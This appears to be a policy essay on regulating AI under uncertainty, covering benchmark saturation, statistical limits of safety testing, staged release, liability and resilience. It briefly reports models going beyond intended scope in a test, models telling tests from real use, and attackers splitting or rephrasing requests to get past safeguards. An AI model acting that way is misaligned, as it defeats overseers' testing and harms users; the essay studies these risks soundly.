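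The formula that relates a model's ability to a question's difficulty gives a rough estimate of how long such a test stays useful. On the scale ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the best score rose from −2.7 to 3.7 in 14 months, or about 0.46 a month. At that rate, a score goes from 10% to 90%, the range in which a test separates models well, in less than ten months. This estimate is only approximate because it treats all the problems as equally hard and progress as steady. An ISO standard takes about three years, so a committee that had started work on Tier 4 the day it appeared would have been less than halfway through when the test stopped being useful.

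FrontierMath measures mathematical skill, which isn't dangerous in itself, but hacking tests have also become too easy for some models. Mythos Preview solved every task on Cybench, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on another security benchmark, ExploitBench.

A law that names a fixed test can therefore fail in two ways. Suppose a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 50% on Tier 4. It would have had no effect while GPT-5.4 Pro held the record at 38%. Once the leading models had all passed 50%, it would have required the same safeguards for a model that barely qualified as for a far stronger one.

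A harder test helps only for a while. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests whether AI systems can prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other systems scored zero, so the test leaves plenty of room for improvement but can't yet rank those four.

Legislators would do better to specify the ability that worries them, name an official to choose the test for it, and require that official to replace the test before models reach the top scores. Developers would lose some certainty and the official would gain power, so the official should publish the reasons for each choice. Legislators also have to decide what happens when no good test exists. If the duty lapses, the law in effect stops applying because the technology has advanced, but if the duty covers every developer until a new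 test is ready, the law becomes precautionary.

### What a clean record can't rule out

A regulator with an excellent, up-to-date test may still miss a dangerous failure because it is rare. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers run *n* independent trials, each with the same chance of failure and none affecting another. If they see no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on *p* at about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of seeing none, (1 − *p*)^*n*, is about 5%. The same limit applied to Waymo's miles.

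After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. The true number may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300. Lowering the upper limit to one failure per million uses would take three million tests without a failure.

A model can also pass testing easily and then fail soon after release. If the true failure rate is one in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of finding no failures, while a million uses have a 63% chance of producing at least one. In early 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If each person used one only once a week, together they would reach a million uses in under 15 minutes.

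A score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number of trials. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra's true rate could still be up to 3% if the zero came from 100 trials, or up to 0.3% if it came from 1,000.

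The rule of three gives too low an upper bound on the failure rate when the trials aren't independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 basic requests, each reworded 100 times, and that rewording a request never changes whether the model fails. The testers have then effectively run only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3%, which would allow 30,000 failures in a million uses.

Conditions also change after release. A developer may update the model or connect it to people's email, and users will ask for things the testers never thought of. The failure rate can then be higher than the upper limit estimated from the earlier tests. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. They add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. When a model does this, its behaviour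 in tests isn't a sample of its behaviour in use.

Attackers break the assumption completely, because they look for requests that work. People can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Suppose a safeguard fails on 3 in 10,000 varied attempts, the highest rate still plausible after 10,000 tests without a failure. A criminal who automates 10,000 attempts then has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The criminal can reuse and share the successful request, and from then on the safeguard may fail nearly every time. More random tests would do little to prevent this, so the money would be better spent on skilled people who try to break the safeguard and on studying near misses.

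### When waiting pays

Whether it is sensible to wait for evidence depends on what will happen in the meantime. Suppose a new AI product has a 25% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes a loss of $10 billion a year. A rule that keeps it off the market prevents the whole loss but costs $2 billion a year in lost benefits. A government looking two years ahead can impose a permanent rule, leave the product on sale for a year and then decide, or impose a rule for a year and then decide. The table uses these invented figures to give the expected cost of each option in billions of dollars.

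| | Evidence comes, harm can be stopped | Evidence comes, harm can't be stopped | No evidence comes, harm can be stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| One-year rule, then decide | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Waiting costs $2.5 billion in expected losses in the first year (25% of $10 billion). If evidence then shows whether the product is dangerous, the government needs the rule in the second year only if it is, which adds an expected $0.5 billion (25% of $2 billion). The total of $3 billion is less than the $4 billion for a permanent rule, so waiting is the better choice. It loses that advantage if the damage continues through the second year whatever the government does, or if the first year produces no evidence, because the government then faces the same decision after a year of exposure to the risk.

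The one-year rule is at least as good as the others in every column, but only because the example assumes researchers can study the product while it is off the market. If they can learn whether it is dangerous only from real use, the one-year rule produces no evidence and costs $4 billion. Waiting is then the cheapest option again, as long as the harm can be stopped.

A harm that can't be stopped also needs less proof, and the example shows how much less. Call the probability of danger *p*, the yearly loss *L*, the yearly cost of the rule *c*, and the number of years *T*. If evidence comes after a year either way, waiting costs *pTL*, because the loss continues to the end. Acting first costs *c* in the first year and then *c* a year only if the danger is real. Acting first is cheaper when

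*p* > *c* / (*TL* − (*T* − 1)*c*)

The threshold is 20% for a harm the government can stop after a year, the same as in the simple break-even formula. If the government can't stop the harm, the threshold falls to about 11% over two years and 2.4% over ten. Irreversibility therefore lowers the burden of proof a good deal, but a one-in-a-million chance of harm still wouldn't justify this rule.

How a company releases a model can determine which case applies, since it can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Bengio and colleagues note that open models have large research and commercial benefits, particularly for people with few resources. A rule against open release may therefore block more benefits than a rule on a closed model, which partly offsets the argument for acting on weaker evidence.

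### Learning with time or learning from use

Two economic models lead to conflicting advice about how fast society should adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual. In their model, every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, but the new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back.

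In the model, people learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes one seem a little less likely, however many sectors use the technology. Delay therefore produces information without risk, and the sectors with the most to lose should wait longest.

Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and an average of 20 years before any danger becomes apparent. Half the sectors that adopt it can't go back. After 20 years with no sign of danger, Bayes' rule lowers the 20% only to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because it increases the possible damage and makes a short delay matter less relative to the large benefits still to come. This applies only when the possible damage is large. If the damage is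 smaller than the benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption.

Companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use at rates that vary by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that lets safer sectors decide whether to use it and bans it in riskier ones until a set date. They caution that their results depend on their assumptions and that nobody knows the right values for the main quantities.

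Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. He supposes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. His model has two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each, and a larger damage *d* if AI is harmful, which has probability *μ*. The second period counts for a fraction *δ* of the first. If society adopts AI everywhere and can reverse the decision, it learns the truth after one period and continues only if AI is harmless. Full adoption is worthwhile when

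*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* > 0

or, rearranged, when

*μ* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs give a plus.) If the damage is four times the benefit and *δ* is 0.9, a government that couldn't learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. One that learns from use should accept a chance of up to about 39%, because it can stop after a bad first period.

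The next table compares Gans's first-period results with those in a world where nobody can learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on current evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption can't be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| People learn from use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in a laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

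The pessimist who speeds up is running a small trial, accepting a limited loss to find out whether more adoption would be safe. Gans's later article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), recommends such small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

Acemoglu and Lensman fear that schools may be unable to stop using language models even after it is clear that they harm learning. Gans worries that a laboratory test would catch the immediate problem, such as essays that no longer show what a student knows, but miss the later benefits of personal tutoring. They could both be right. They disagree mostly about two factual questions: whether schools could stop using the models, and whether a short trial would reveal the long-term effects.

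Laboratory learning seems the better assumption for a criminal's attack on the power grid, because testers can learn a lot from replica networks and learning from use would mean waiting for a blackout. Gans's model fits better for a chatbot's effects on friendships or jobs, because no laboratory comes close to real life. But neither model includes rivals. A planner could spread adoption over 40 years only by controlling everyone's technology, whereas Anthropic's lead with Mythos Preview was about seven months.

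### The case for resilience

All these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has a usable one for the worst risks. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify an estimate. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. An astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact from physics and the record of smaller impacts, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

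Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of risk estimates it can't justify to them. Their best evidence that estimates of extinction risk from AI fail this test is a forecasting tournament from late 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. Track records can't settle who is right, because greatly overestimating very rare events barely lowers a forecaster's score on ordinary questions. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, under one common scoring rule, it could take around 100 million forecasts to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%.

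A reader of AI as Normal Technology replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. That is a good answer to anyone who treats a risk as zero because it can't be estimated. But as the reader acknowledged, it doesn't justify any particular restriction.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to describe ignorance without hiding it in one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. You know that the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 (the "Belief") and at most 4/6 (the "Plausibility"), depending on the three sides you haven't seen. A single estimate of one in three would hide that range. Likewise, an expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe might have solid evidence for that figure or almost none. Lohn would have policymakers ask how strong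 the evidence is for the risk and how strong it is against it. The answers would still be opinions, and a wide gap between them wouldn't settle whether to act, but it would suggest that research is worth paying for.

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Their fullest case for it is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight Institute in May 2026. They wrote it in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that even AI's developers struggle to foresee its dangers, and that this could justify banning the sale of some products. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it rests on anticipated harms, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

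They object that such restrictions rely on a single chokepoint. Limits on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. The methods for building AI are widely known, and openly available models are only months behind the best. To keep a dangerous ability out of reach, a government would have to control more and more, from open models to ordinary paid access.

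Cybersecurity offers a precedent, because programs that search for software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems than attackers had, and software became safer. For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay people who report flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and help schools, hospitals and power grids find and repair their weaknesses. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI, so they don't depend on a forecast about AI.

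Resilience requires many organisations to spend money and cooperate, and they admit that the US government is bad at organising this. They also accept that the change won't be smooth and that limiting access may help in the short run. Resilience is less useful against a harm from which people can't recover, though DNA screening would make such a harm less likely.

Short delays and resilience work best together. Suppose 1,000 utilities have a flaw that a new model could exploit, and technicians can fix it at 50 utilities a month. Exposure is the number of utilities still unprotected each month, summed over the months after the model's release.

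| | Repair 50 a month | Repair 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10,000 utility-months | 5,000 utility-months |
| Release after seven months | 4,225 utility-months | 450 utility-months |

Doubling the repair rate halves the exposure, and a seven-month delay cuts it by 58%. Doing both cuts it by more than 95%, because few utilities remain unprotected when the model comes out. A delay achieves nothing if nobody repairs anything during it. The figures are invented, and they also depend on no rival releasing a similar model sooner.

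### Staged release, temporary rules and liability

Several measures fall between a ban and doing nothing, and they suit different kinds of late evidence.

| | Tests go out of date | The harm is rare | The harm can't be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Gives testers time to catch up | Limits the failures at each stage | Helps until the files are public |
| Temporary rule | Lets officials change the test at review | Helps if someone collects near misses | Prevents harm while researchers study it |
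| Liability | Needs no test in advance | Makes the company pay if it happens | Fails if the company can't pay |
| Duty to produce evidence | Helps keep tests current | Reveals near misses | Warns people but doesn't prevent the harm |

In a *staged release*, a company gives a model to a few users first and adds more if nothing goes wrong. The rule of three can guide how fast to expand. After *n* uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/*n*, so another *n* uses should produce no more than about three failures. If the company doubles total use at each stage, this limit of three applies to every stage. Going from 10,000 uses to a million takes seven doublings, or seven months at one doubling a month. Jumping straight to a million could cause up to about 300 failures.

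Staged release works only if early users resemble later ones, and companies usually begin with customers they trust. Their use can reveal accidents, but little about what criminals would do. The stages also have to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, but planned to offer it to all its paying ChatGPT subscribers within days. That is enough time to find a crash or an obvious loophole, but not a slow effect such as loss of skill.

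A *temporary rule* expires or comes up for review on a set date. It suits a danger that researchers can study without putting the product on sale, as the two-year example showed. Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox is a version of this rule, with the longest bans in the sectors where the damage could be greatest. But setting a date doesn't produce evidence, as Virginia's rule on police face recognition showed, and lawmakers can change the date, as the EU did.

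The default at the deadline also affects who gains by withholding data. Opponents of the rule gain if it lapses unless someone proves it is needed, while supporters gain if it continues unless someone proves it is unnecessary. A legislature can weaken both incentives by paying for an independent study at the start and requiring the companies that hold the data to hand it over before the review.

*Liability* makes a company pay for the harm it causes. The government doesn't have to forecast the harm, and the company has a reason to use what it privately knows about its product. Liability works well for frequent, moderate harms with a clear cause, and less well for a blackout that a criminal planned with the help of several models. In a catastrophe, a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 0.4% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The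 expected loss to society is $4 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $200 million. It would refuse to spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that removed the danger, although the benefit to society would be eight times the cost. Compulsory insurance could close some of the gap, but insurers would need to know the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody knows.

A *duty to produce evidence*, such as testing, monitoring or reporting near misses, is the least burdensome of the four and makes the others work better. Companies can use the evidence to decide when to move to the next stage, and legislatures can review it. In Gans's terms, the duty improves learning without requiring wider use. Most of this work is still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but only a few jurisdictions had begun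 to turn such practices into law.

The duty is worth little if nobody in government can understand the results. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments need years to build the capacity to oversee very powerful AI, so they have to start before it exists. The argument depends on a real possibility that within ten years AI will transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. A government that doubts this could still hire a few dozen specialists and build some replica networks. If the danger never appears, it will have wasted their salaries, although the specialists could have spent the time finding ordinary flaws in the grid. A government that starts hiring only after the danger appears will have no one to run the tests.
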